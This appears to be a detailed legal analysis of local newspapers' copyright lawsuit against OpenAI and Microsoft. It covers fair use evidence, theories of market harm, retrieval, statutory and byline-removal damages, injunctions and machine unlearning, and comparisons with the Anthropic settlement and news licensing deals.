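OpenAI's easiest argument is that the articles are published and mostly factual. The company says the sports results from 13 July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snowfall totals have little or no copyright protection. Local newspapers print a lot of similar material, such as bowling scores and lists of weekend events. Their columns and longer reports have more protection. However, the nature of the copied work rarely decides a fair use case.

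The news plaintiffs emphasise that the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI says copying that much was reasonable for training. It relies on the Google Books case, where the Second Circuit gave less weight to how much Google copied internally than to how much it showed the public. Under that approach, Stein would need to know how often ChatGPT gives users the text of an article.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million chats

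The main evidence on this is a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over in November 2025. That month, OpenAI (2025) told her it had proposed to find the relevant ones by n-gram matching, which looks for runs of *n* words that appear in two texts, such as ten-word runs found in both ChatGPT's answers and a newspaper's archive. This finds copied sentences but misses an answer that retells an article paragraph by paragraph in different words.

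OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the news plaintiffs' works and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, equal to 0.00012% of the conversations. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts found similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate is less than one conversation in 20 million, so it presumably comes from the larger set of 108 million that the experts also examined. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words long.

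OpenAI's expert also tried to force the models to copy articles. He sent more than 9,400 specially designed prompts about 19 randomly chosen articles and got back an average of 2.3% of each, or about 18 words of an 800-word story. Google won the Google Books case even though the plaintiffs' researchers saw 16% of a book through repeated searches.

The news plaintiffs' figure of 10.8 million works is the number of articles that allegedly went into the companies' systems. It doesn't conflict with the 24 matches, which are passages that came out. The news plaintiffs say OpenAI infringed as soon as it made its own copies, whatever it later showed to users. OpenAI says that what users see is crucial to whether the copying was fair.

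OpenAI also makes the result look better by reporting it as a share of all conversations. Many of those are about recipes, homework or code, which lowers the percentage. In a billion conversations, a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 copied passages. That is still very few, and a 43-word passage would rarely replace a whole article.

In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, the news plaintiffs ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company violated court orders and failed to preserve conversations. They also ask the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their work in ChatGPT's answers. If they succeeded, OpenAI would lose some of its best evidence, and Stein would start from the assumption that ChatGPT's answers did use their work in this way.

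The experts looked only for the news plaintiffs' works, so a chat that copied The Rye Record wouldn't have counted as a match.

### What harm counts?

The local papers' case differs most from the Times's on market effect. Their businesses are more fragile, but they have less evidence of how AI has affected them.

#### Lost readers

Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, studied individual users' data and found that adopting ChatGPT did not affect visits to the news plaintiffs' websites. OpenAI also says the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and has more revenue than ever. But financial results vary among the news plaintiffs. PPC Land notes that in August 2026 the Times reported a 20.7% rise in digital advertising revenue, and a day later Ziff Davis wrote off $54.8 million on its health websites.

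Most of the news plaintiffs' evidence is blacked out. It includes Microsoft's records showing that people clicked through to the plaintiffs' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results. The plaintiffs also cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, who said that Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a website in 2015, while OpenAI was copying 1,500 by June 2025. These figures suggest that OpenAI sends publishers very little traffic for what it copies, but they don't measure how many readers publishers have lost.

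Even a proven loss might not count against fair use. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit said that an author might lose a sale because a snippet gave a reader the one fact she needed. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so it generally doesn't prevent that kind of harm. If ChatGPT tells a reader how the Cape Girardeau council voted, the Southeast Missourian may lose a visit but have no claim. The newspaper would have a better argument if the answer also followed the reporter's wording or selection of details.

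To prove that ChatGPT has taken their readers and advertising, the local publishers would have to separate its effect from a decline in local newspapers that began long before it existed. The Times's record revenue doesn't disprove their claim, but Goldfarb's method may not work for them. He had too little data to do his user-level study for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he used their overall web traffic instead. A paper as small as The Mountain Home News would probably be even harder to study.

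Missing market data should hurt OpenAI and Microsoft more than the newspapers, because fair use is a defence. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit required the copier to produce favourable evidence about the market.

#### Market dilution

Under a newer theory of harm called market dilution, a model can damage a market by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies anyone's sentences. Judge Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the news plaintiffs quote him to argue that news may be more vulnerable to such competition than other kinds of writing.

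Their main example is "pink slime", low-quality material that looks like local journalism but is plagiarised or remixed from real news sources. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. They say that a company called Prism News has four employees and runs 200 AI-generated publications that pose as local newsrooms and hobby sites. CherryRoad, by comparison, has about three employees per outlet.

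Opponents argue that copyright has never protected anyone from competition in general. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published something. Alsup had similarly compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied that a child who learns from books is very different from a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

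The plaintiffs in the multidistrict litigation have lost some of their evidence for dilution. Stein struck a paper on the subject by the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty, and an expert report based on it, after the plaintiffs chose not to oppose OpenAI's request, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

The dilution argument only partly fits the local publishers' case. Fake local newsrooms support it because they imitate these newspapers directly. But training alone can't give a model the result of last night's council vote, and in many towns only one newspaper sent a reporter. To publish the result, a site needs that reporter's article or the council's records. If the site has a chatbot rewrite the article, the newspaper's complaint is about that use of its article, which has little to do with large volumes of generic text or with training on articles from 2019.

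#### Lost licence fees

Copying can also cost an owner the fee it would have charged for permission. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists, the Second Circuit said such losses count against fair use if the market for licences is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

Counting lost licence fees as market harm risks circular reasoning. An owner can always say it would have charged for the disputed use, but the copier owes nothing if the use is fair. Courts therefore don't let owners claim lost fees for transformative uses. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected claims of harm to a market for training licences on similar grounds, but in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge in Delaware accepted that there was a potential market for AI training data.

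The news plaintiffs point out that AI developers already pay for news. The Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor counters that some of these deals buy access to material or avoid lawsuits, which doesn't prove that a broader market exists. He also argues that developers could not license content on the scale of the internet.

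The local publishers have little evidence of a market for licensing their articles to AI companies, because small papers have had no part in such deals. They could argue that a market is likely to develop through collective licensing, since an AI company that wouldn't negotiate with a three-person weekly might deal with a group representing 400 papers. To support that argument, they would need evidence of a willing buyer.

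### Why retrieval is harder to defend

To answer a question about current events, ChatGPT gets links and short extracts from Bing, requests the pages that look relevant and picks out useful passages. OpenAI says it doesn't show users those passages and that the model limits how many words from any single source can appear in its answer.

OpenAI argues that this is also fair use because it copies pages internally only to extract facts. It gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT read and synthesize fifty sources on hurricanes or headphones. Much local news doesn't fit that example. There may be only one article about the Boonville school budget, and an answer drawn from it is more likely to follow its structure and wording than an answer drawn from fifty sources.

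Two earlier rulings show the risk for OpenAI. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled against a service that recorded television news and let customers search it and watch clips. The court found the search function somewhat transformative, but held that the service gave customers too much of Fox's material and deprived Fox of licence fees. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge in Manhattan rejected fair use for a service that sent its customers excerpts from online news stories. Both services delivered the original footage or text, while ChatGPT mostly writes its own sentences. Much therefore depends on how closely its answers follow the articles.

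The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, made the same distinction between training and retrieval in a brief supporting neither side. It agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Wikimedia has an interest here, since its articles are an obvious source for a chatbot's answers. Still, treating the two uses separately fits the Second Circuit's decisions better than giving one answer for both.

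#### Did the newspapers consent by doing nothing?

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that the newspapers gave it an implied licence for retrieval. In March 2023 it announced the name of its browsing crawler, ChatGPT-User, and explained how websites could block it with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the crawler. OpenAI says it could take that silence as consent. The news plaintiffs reply that copyright holders don't have to opt out, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

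The judge in the *Meltwater* case rejected a similar defence. OpenAI says the judge misunderstood robots.txt because the defendant offered no expert evidence about it.

The implied-licence argument looks weaker against small papers because it depends on the newspaper having known about the crawler. OpenAI has evidence that people at the Times knew. It would need similar evidence for The Rye Record, whose staff of three may never have heard of ChatGPT-User. An implied licence also would not cover anything OpenAI copied from a site after the publisher had disallowed OpenAI's crawler.

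### The government and other outsiders

On 1 September 2026, three days before the summary judgment motions, the US government supported OpenAI's position that training is fair use. Federal law lets the Department of Justice give a court its views in any case that concerns the country's interests, but Stein doesn't have to follow them. The department argues that training is extraordinarily transformative and that a ruling against it would harm national security and help foreign competitors. It also says that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford them, and "legacy media outlets", which would collect most of the money.

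The 35 local publishers are hardly old media giants, but the department may be right about who would collect the fees. If AI companies paid by volume, The Rye Record would earn very little for its estimated 280 pages in C4.

The department's reasoning on market effect has a weakness. It says Stein must judge training separately from anything the models later write, so competition from their output doesn't count. Yet the public benefits it cites in favour of training, such as new stories, songs and scientific work, also come from that output. Sag, who also thinks training is highly transformative, says the test is what models produce under realistic conditions. If Stein considers the benefits of the output, he should also consider the harm.

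The department said nothing definite about retrieval, and it accepted that individual answers might infringe. The news plaintiffs asked Stein to give the department's statement little weight, arguing that it ignored the evidence in the case and the views of the Copyright Office (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement*, 2026). The Office had appeared to endorse a version of the dilution theory in a May 2025 report.

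On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers and ProPublica among the plaintiffs' supporters. The two newspaper groups speak for the industry's smaller publishers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and several technology trade groups support the companies. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of the briefs, reports that most of the 52 it counted favour the copyright owners. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 submissions that support fair use and left out the rest. Stein will care more about the arguments than the number of briefs on each side.

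### What other courts have decided

Three American rulings on AI training dominate the argument, and none of them binds Stein.

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling on fair use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (Delaware, February 2025) | Summaries of legal points, to build a competing legal search tool | Not fair use | The Third Circuit has ruled on an appeal |
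| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (San Francisco, June 2025) | Books, to train language models | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (San Francisco, June 2025) | Books, to train language models | Fair use, on the evidence those authors presented | The ruling left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them |

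Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw, its legal research service, to Ross Intelligence, which wanted to compete with it. Ross then trained its search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's decision. Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw. He noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, since it found existing court opinions and didn't write new text.

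The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and two neighbouring states, has since ruled in the case. In October OpenAI told Stein that its training was different from what that court had considered. Companies usually make this argument about rulings that hurt them, so the Third Circuit probably rejected Ross's defence, at least in part. The local publishers could liken Copilot's answers about local news to Ross's substitute for Westlaw, but the comparison is weaker for training in general, since OpenAI didn't build its models mainly to replace newspapers.

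In *Bartz*, Alsup ruled separately on training and on how Anthropic had acquired the books. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review his ruling on training. His ruling on piracy is of little help to the local publishers because they mostly allege copying from the open web. Proof that OpenAI bypassed their paywalls would make their case more similar to *Bartz*.

*Kadrey* is more useful to the newspapers than Meta's victory suggests. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence of market harm, but he thought developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. According to Axios, the Times says its case is different because it can show that ChatGPT's answers compete with its journalism. The local publishers have not yet produced such evidence, and without it they could lose for the same reason the authors did.

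### When will Stein rule?

The two sides filed replies to each other's motions on 23 October. In March they had asked to finish the written arguments by 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). A later two-week extension would have moved that date to about 20 November.

The separate briefing on claims about OpenAI's retrieval and chatbot answers runs until 18 December, if the news plaintiffs met Stein's November deadline for raising those claims.

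OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for a hearing, but as of late November 2026, the press had reported neither a hearing date nor a decision. Stein can grant summary judgment only where the important facts aren't in genuine dispute, so he may leave some questions to a jury, possibly including the economists' disagreement about lost traffic.

### What would a ruling mean for the local publishers?

Their own case may be on hold until Stein decides. After that, the effect of his ruling depends on who wins.

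#### If OpenAI loses

The local publishers could try to use a doctrine called issue preclusion to stop OpenAI from arguing the same point again. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let shareholders rely on a finding that the government had won against the same company in a separate suit. A judge can allow this if the earlier court decided the identical issue, the decision was necessary to its judgment, and the defendant had a full and fair chance to argue the issue.

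The publishers would have to wait for a sufficiently final decision. If Stein denied OpenAI's motion and sent fair use to a jury, his ruling would decide nothing they could use. OpenAI could also settle with the Times before a final judgment.

They would also have to show that the issue was identical. OpenAI collected text from every newspaper in much the same way and for much the same purpose, but the effect on the market differs between newspapers. If Stein rejected fair use because OpenAI had damaged the Times's licensing business, OpenAI could fairly object that he had not decided anything about the Fort Scott Tribune's licensing business.

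Even if the publishers met these conditions, Stein could still refuse, because the Supreme Court warned in *Parklane* against rewarding plaintiffs who wait to see who wins. It helps the publishers that they sued before any ruling on fair use, but they did so two and a half years after the Times sued.

#### If OpenAI wins

OpenAI couldn't use the same doctrine against the local publishers. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed that a judgment generally doesn't bind people who weren't parties to the case, because they haven't had a chance to argue their own side in court. The narrow exceptions include someone who controlled the earlier lawsuit or agreed to accept its result. The publishers should therefore make sure that any agreement to pause their case doesn't also commit them to accept the result of another.

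Stein would probably rule the same way again unless the publishers brought him different facts. If the Second Circuit upheld his ruling, he would also have to follow its interpretation of the law. The publishers' best hope would be evidence that ChatGPT or Copilot often answers questions about a town by closely following the only newspaper that covers it.

#### If the result is mixed

Stein could find training fair and retrieval unfair. The five registered publishers would then lose most of Count I as it stands, but could still sue over answers that drew on their registered articles. The other 30 would be worse off, because their claim over removed bylines and notices depends heavily on the training being unlawful. To benefit from the ruling on retrieval, they would have to register their recent articles and bring a new claim.

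## What could the publishers win?

The publishers name no total in their complaint, though nine other newspapers asked OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion in November 2025. The size of any award here depends mainly on whether the judge counts each article separately. If he does, and OpenAI loses on every point, the 35 publishers could win tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for removed bylines and copyright notices. If he doesn't, they could win on every point and still recover less than the lawsuit cost.

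At the end of the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers ask for the following:

| Remedy | Who could get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages for infringement | The five registered publishers | They must have registered the works in time |
| Statutory damages for removed bylines and notices | All 35, from OpenAI only | Proving what OpenAI intended and knew |
| Actual damages and the companies' profits | The five for infringement, all 35 for removal | Tracing the money to the violation |
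| A permanent ban on the unlawful conduct | The five for infringement, all 35 for removal | Showing that money isn't enough |
| Removal of registered works from models and training data | The five | Taking an article out of a trained model |
| Costs and legal fees | Any publisher that wins | The judge's discretion and, for infringement, late registration |

A publisher can't collect both statutory damages and actual losses for the same claim, but it can wait until just before the final judgment to choose between them.

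### Statutory damages for infringement

A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving what it lost. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) sets the range at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing. Another section of the Copyright Act largely rules out that argument when the published copy carried a copyright notice, and the publishers say every page of their sites did.

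A publisher can receive one award per work, however many times a defendant copied it. If OpenAI trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same Concord Monitor article, the article still counts once. Adding Microsoft as a defendant doesn't double the award either, because companies that are jointly liable for an infringement owe a single award between them. A separate infringement could bring a separate award, for example if Copilot reproduced an article in an answer and OpenAI had no part in it.

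#### Works registered too late

Section 412 of the Copyright Act rules out statutory damages and legal fees if the infringement began after publication but before registration, unless the owner registered the work within three months of publication.

Suppose the Concord Monitor published a story on 1 March 2019 and OpenAI copied it on 1 April. If the paper registered the story by 1 June, it could claim statutory damages. If it registered in August, it could still sue, but only for its actual losses and a share of OpenAI's profits. The five registered publishers list their registrations in exhibits to the complaint, and the registration dates will determine how many of their articles qualify for statutory damages.

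The rule makes late registration much less attractive to Ogden and the other 29 publishers. Courts generally treat a series of similar infringements by one defendant as beginning with the first, so a new round of training on a 2019 article probably wouldn't give Ogden a new chance at statutory damages. For new articles, a paper can stay within the three-month period by registering its website every month. The Wisconsin Newspaper Association's *Copyright Office rule allows publishers to register online content* (2026) says that because of the cost of federal litigation, publishers can't realistically enforce their copyrights unless they can recover statutory damages and legal fees.

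#### Articles or issues?

Under the statute, "all the parts of a compilation" also count as one work when a court calculates statutory damages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Collective Works* gives a newspaper with many articles as an example of a collective work, which is a type of compilation. So if OpenAI copied ten stories from the same issue of the Southeast Missourian, the paper might get one award instead of ten.

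The leading case in New York is *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). The Second Circuit allowed one award per music album, even though the owner had registered the songs individually, and upheld an award of only $2,400, Mondaq (2010) reported. The number of awards depended on how the owner had issued the music. A blog post on the decision, *2d Cir* (2010), explains that someone who took ten songs from ten different albums would owe ten awards. By the same logic, ten stories from ten issues of a newspaper would earn ten awards.

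The U.S. Copyright Office applied this reading to news websites in 2024. It said a publisher who registers a site as a compilation may seek only one award for the compilation, even if the defendant copied every article in it. The Copyright Alliance (2024), which represents copyright owners, had argued that an article with independent economic value should qualify for its own award. Some courts use that test, but the Second Circuit rejected it in *Bryant*, and the Office declined to adopt it.

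A later case gives the five publishers a better argument. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had sold individually as well as on albums. A newspaper story on the web has its own address, and a reader can open it without seeing the rest of that day's paper. The publishers could say that they issued each story individually online, even if they issued the stories together in print. OpenAI could answer that a newspaper's website is itself a compilation, and that nobody sold the stories one at a time.

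#### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that one of the five publishers proves that OpenAI copied 1,000 of its articles, that the articles appeared in 200 print issues, and that the publisher registered all of them in time. Suppose it also wins its claim over the bylines and notices removed from those articles.

| Claim and method of counting | Number counted | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
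|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement, by article | 1,000 | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |
| Infringement, by issue | 200 | $150,000 | $6 million | $30 million |
| Removal, by article | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million | No higher range |

Counting by issue instead of by article cuts the infringement award by four-fifths, and the cut would be larger if each issue had contained more of the copied stories. The minimum award for removal is more than three times the minimum for infringement counted by article, and almost 17 times the minimum counted by issue.

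### Why the removal claim could be worth more

The U.S. Code's *Civil remedies* section sets statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 "for each violation" for removing copyright information. That section has no equivalent of the compilation rule. Section 412 doesn't apply either, because it limits only the damages and fees available for infringement. A publisher can therefore recover at least $2,500 for the removal of copyright information from an unregistered article, even though it couldn't recover statutory damages for infringement of the same article.

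Across the whole group, Count III could bring far more than the infringement claims. If OpenAI's filter kept one in ten of the newspapers' estimated pages in C4, as assumed earlier, OpenAI would have about 30,000 of their pages, including 1,800 from the five registered publishers. If each page were an article the newspaper owned, and each removal a separate violation, the total for Count III would be between $75 million and $750 million. Ogden's share would be more than $40 million even at the minimum. The five publishers' infringement awards, counted by article and without proof of wilfulness, would total between $1.35 million and $54 million.

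Other news publishers have had similar reasons to bring this claim. Nieman Lab (2024) found that Raw Story and AlterNet together had more than 56,000 entries in OpenAI's own list of WebText's sources. Damages of $2,500 for each entry would total more than $140 million.

A jury has already awarded a news publisher more for removing or altering copyright information than for infringement. Energy Intelligence Group, which publishes the newsletter Oil Daily, sued an investment firm whose employees shared one subscription. According to the legal research site Midpage, the jury in 2017 awarded $15,000 for each of 39 infringed works, or $585,000, and $2,500 for each of 425 alterations of copyright information, or about $1.06 million. The judge threw out the larger sum because the jury had found that the publisher could have avoided those violations. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit held that failing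 to limit one's losses isn't a complete defence to statutory damages, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Energy Intelligence Group, Inc. v. Kayne Anderson Capital Advisors, LP* (2020) explains. That ruling would help the local publishers if OpenAI argued that they should have blocked its crawlers sooner, although the Fifth Circuit's rulings don't bind a New York court.

The biggest uncertainty is the meaning of "each violation", which the statute doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that running one script over one dataset was one violation, however many bylines it removed. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania similarly counted one violation when the news agency had allegedly sent a photograph to more than 1,000 subscribers. But counting by article seems more natural in the local publishers' case, because it involves many works with separate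 bylines rather than one work sent to many recipients. The publishers could also ask for more than one award per article if the same page was in both WebText and Common Crawl and OpenAI removed the byline from both copies.

A very large total would also invite a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court said in 1919 that a statutory penalty can violate due process if it is wholly out of proportion to the offence. The publishers also get nothing under Count III unless they prove that OpenAI had the required state of mind, which is the weakest part of that claim.

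### Was the infringement wilful?

Proving wilfulness would raise the maximum for each infringed work from $30,000 to $150,000 but leave the minimum at $750. To prove it in New York, a publisher must show that the defendant knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or deliberately ignored them.

The publishers begin by saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in testimony to the British House of Lords that leading AI models would be "impossible to train" without copyrighted material. Later in the Richner Communications complaint, they attribute the same words to OpenAI. Their footnote there cites written evidence that the company submitted to a Lords committee on 5 December 2023, rather than testimony by Altman. The Daily News group had also described a similar statement as Altman's testimony in its 2024 complaint, according to Law360's *Alden Newspapers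 Allege OpenAI, Microsoft Rip Off IP*, so the local papers' lawyers may have repeated an older mistake.

The content of the statement matters more than the misattribution. It shows that OpenAI knew its data contained protected works, but not that the company thought it was breaking the law. Copyright covers almost everything people write today, including forum posts and shopping reviews, and using copyrighted material is lawful if the use is fair. In the same submission, OpenAI said it believed copyright law does not forbid training. The company wrote the submission after training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

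The publishers also cite reports that Altman clashed in 2023 with Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member, over a paper she had co-written that mentioned copyright problems with ChatGPT. This suggests that he knew about the criticism, but he could have disagreed with it. The publishers also point to the copyright notices and terms of service on their sites. These are better evidence, although a crawler can collect a page without any employee reading them.

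By the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had been sued over the same practices, and the publishers' best argument for wilfulness is that the companies then "pressed forward undeterred." But a company that continues because it reasonably believes it has a defence isn't necessarily reckless, even if the defence fails. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a copy shop's fair use defence but overturned the finding of wilfulness because the law had been unsettled. OpenAI can now point to two federal judges who found training to be fair use, and to the support of the Department of Justice. It would have more trouble defending itself if an engineer had knowingly got around a local paper's paywall.

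### Actual losses and the companies' profits

The publishers describe four kinds of financial harm:

- readers who get the news from a chatbot don't subscribe, which also reduces licensing and other direct revenue;
- fewer readers means less advertising revenue;
- advertisers and potential licensees have less reason to sign contracts with the newspapers;
- newspapers with less money find it harder to hire and keep journalists.

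All four are plausible, but the publishers put no figure on any of them and don't identify a lost subscriber, advertiser or contract. To recover actual damages, each publisher would have to show what it would have earned if the companies had not broken the law. That means ruling out other causes of its losses, such as the industry's long decline and search traffic lost to Google's AI summaries.

A good study would start with records of visits, subscriptions and advertising from several years before ChatGPT. An economist could then compare stories that ChatGPT or Copilot had retrieved with similar stories that they hadn't, or compare papers that blocked the crawlers with papers that didn't. It would be useful evidence if the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette lost visits mainly on stories that the chatbots had answered questions about. The study would also have to separate infringing answers from lawful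 ones that gave only facts. Count III would be even harder, because the publishers would need to show a loss from the missing bylines themselves.

A lost licence fee is easier to prove than lost readers. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a designer sued after The Gap used his eyewear in an advertisement without permission. The Second Circuit held that he could recover the fair market value of a licence. Some of the local publishers already license articles to other media companies, museums and libraries, and those contracts could help establish a price. Ogden could also seek this remedy if it registered its old articles now, because section 412 doesn't bar actual damages.

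The publishers can also ask for the profits that the companies made from the infringement. Under the U.S. Code, the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must prove its expenses and the share of profit that came from other sources. But the court in *On Davis* also held that the revenue must be reasonably connected to the infringement, and refused to start from the Gap's total sales. For the same reason, the five publishers couldn't start from Microsoft's $82.9 billion in quarterly revenue.

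OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month is more closely connected, but the publishers' share of it would be small. The five publishers account for about one in 20,000 tokens in C4. By a very crude estimate, the same share of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.2 million a year for all five combined, before expenses. OpenAI has spent more than it earned for most of its history, so there may be no profit to divide.

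### Who pays the lawyers?

American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, but the Copyright Act lets a judge make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. Section 412 limits this remedy in infringement claims to owners who registered their work in time. The judge can also award fees to any publisher that wins a claim over removed copyright information, whether or not it registered the work.

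The same rules allow OpenAI and Microsoft to ask for their legal fees if they win. That would alarm a company with three employees, but an award seems unlikely. The Supreme Court has told judges to give substantial weight to whether the losing side's position was reasonable, and many of the questions in this case are unsettled.

### Could a court order the companies to stop?

A permanent injunction doesn't follow automatically from a finding of infringement. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also use for copyright, a plaintiff must show that:

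- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money can't adequately compensate it;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- an order wouldn't harm the public interest.

The publishers can fairly say that lost readers are hard to count and harder to win back. OpenAI would reply that the publishers' main complaint is about not being paid, which money can fix. The outcome would probably depend on how much the order covered. Shutting down ChatGPT would affect more than 900 million weekly users to protect a tiny part of its training data. An order to stop retrieving the five publishers' registered articles would be a small burden on OpenAI and Microsoft and would address the ongoing harm. OpenAI might argue that even this is unnecessary because a newspaper can already block its crawlers.

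#### Taking articles out of a model

The publishers also ask for an order removing "all copies of Registered Works" from OpenAI's and Microsoft's models and training sets. The request covers only the five registered publishers. They rely on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. The section also covers moulds, film negatives and other articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. Even if a judge decided that a model isn't a copy, the publishers could use that wording to argue that a model that reproduces articles is like a printing plate.

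For the other 30, the law against removing copyright information separately allows a court to order that a product "involved in the violation" be modified or destroyed. The publishers don't list this remedy, although their request for any other appropriate relief might cover it.

The Daily News group asked in 2024 for the destruction of all models and training sets that included its work, Law360 reported. The local publishers' request sounds more modest but is technically harder to carry out. OpenAI could delete a whole model in minutes, and it could delete a newspaper's articles from a dataset fairly easily if the files still recorded their web addresses. Removing the articles' influence from a trained model is harder because the same parameters that help it reproduce a Concord Monitor story also help it write other text.

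The surest way to remove the articles' influence from a model is to retrain it without them, which is enormously expensive for a large model. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model so it behaves as though it had never seen particular text. *MUSE*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Shi and colleagues, tested eight of these methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most made the model less able to recite the text, but they often made it worse at other tasks and worked poorly when removal requests were large or repeated. Both problems would matter for five publishers with thousands of articles, especially if other newspapers won similar orders.

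Unlearning may also leave the text in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and stored their parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory. Before this compression, models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. Afterward, they retained 83%. The methods had apparently hidden much of the material without erasing it.

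A judge could order the companies to delete the articles from their datasets, filter copied text out of answers and keep the articles out of future models, without making them destroy an existing model. A filter would leave the model unchanged but stop users from seeing the copied text. According to the committee report printed with section 503 in the U.S. Code, Congress wanted courts to be able to avoid "needless waste". Destroying a model over a few thousand articles would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

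### How do other payments compare?

The best-known comparison is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors and publishers. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before legal fees and costs, four times the $750 minimum. At that rate, the five registered publishers would get $5.4 million for 1,800 articles. If the court counted issues rather than articles, and each issue contained five of the articles, they would get about $1.1 million.

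The local publishers probably couldn't expect that rate. The Anthropic case was about pirated books (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026), whereas the local publishers mostly allege copying from the open web. The authors also sued as a class, which exposed Anthropic to hundreds of thousands of awards in one trial, while the local publishers are suing only for themselves. A book is also usually longer than a news story and is sold individually.

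The settlement is a warning to the other 30 publishers because it covered only books registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled objections from people who had not registered their works, explaining that they could still bring their own claims. An agreement on the same terms would pay Ogden nothing. It would also allow later lawsuits, because the authors kept their claims over Anthropic's outputs and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

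Licensing deals suggest lower prices. In 2024 Axios described the early agreements with the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Axel Springer as worth "millions of dollars annually". The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times claims about 6 million works in its lawsuit, so Amazon's payment would equal roughly $3 or $4 per article per year. At $4 a page, the local publishers would receive about $1.2 million a year for all their estimated pages in C4, including about $660,000 for Ogden and $1,100 for The Rye Record.

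That calculation probably undervalues new local reporting. Amazon is paying the Times for a continuing supply of news, recipes and sports coverage as well as for its archive, and an AI company might pay more for a new council story than for one from 2019. But the Times has a famous name and far more bargaining power than a small weekly. For most of the 35 publishers, an ordinary licence for their old articles would bring in less than a reporter's salary, so their best chance of a large payment is the threat of statutory damages.
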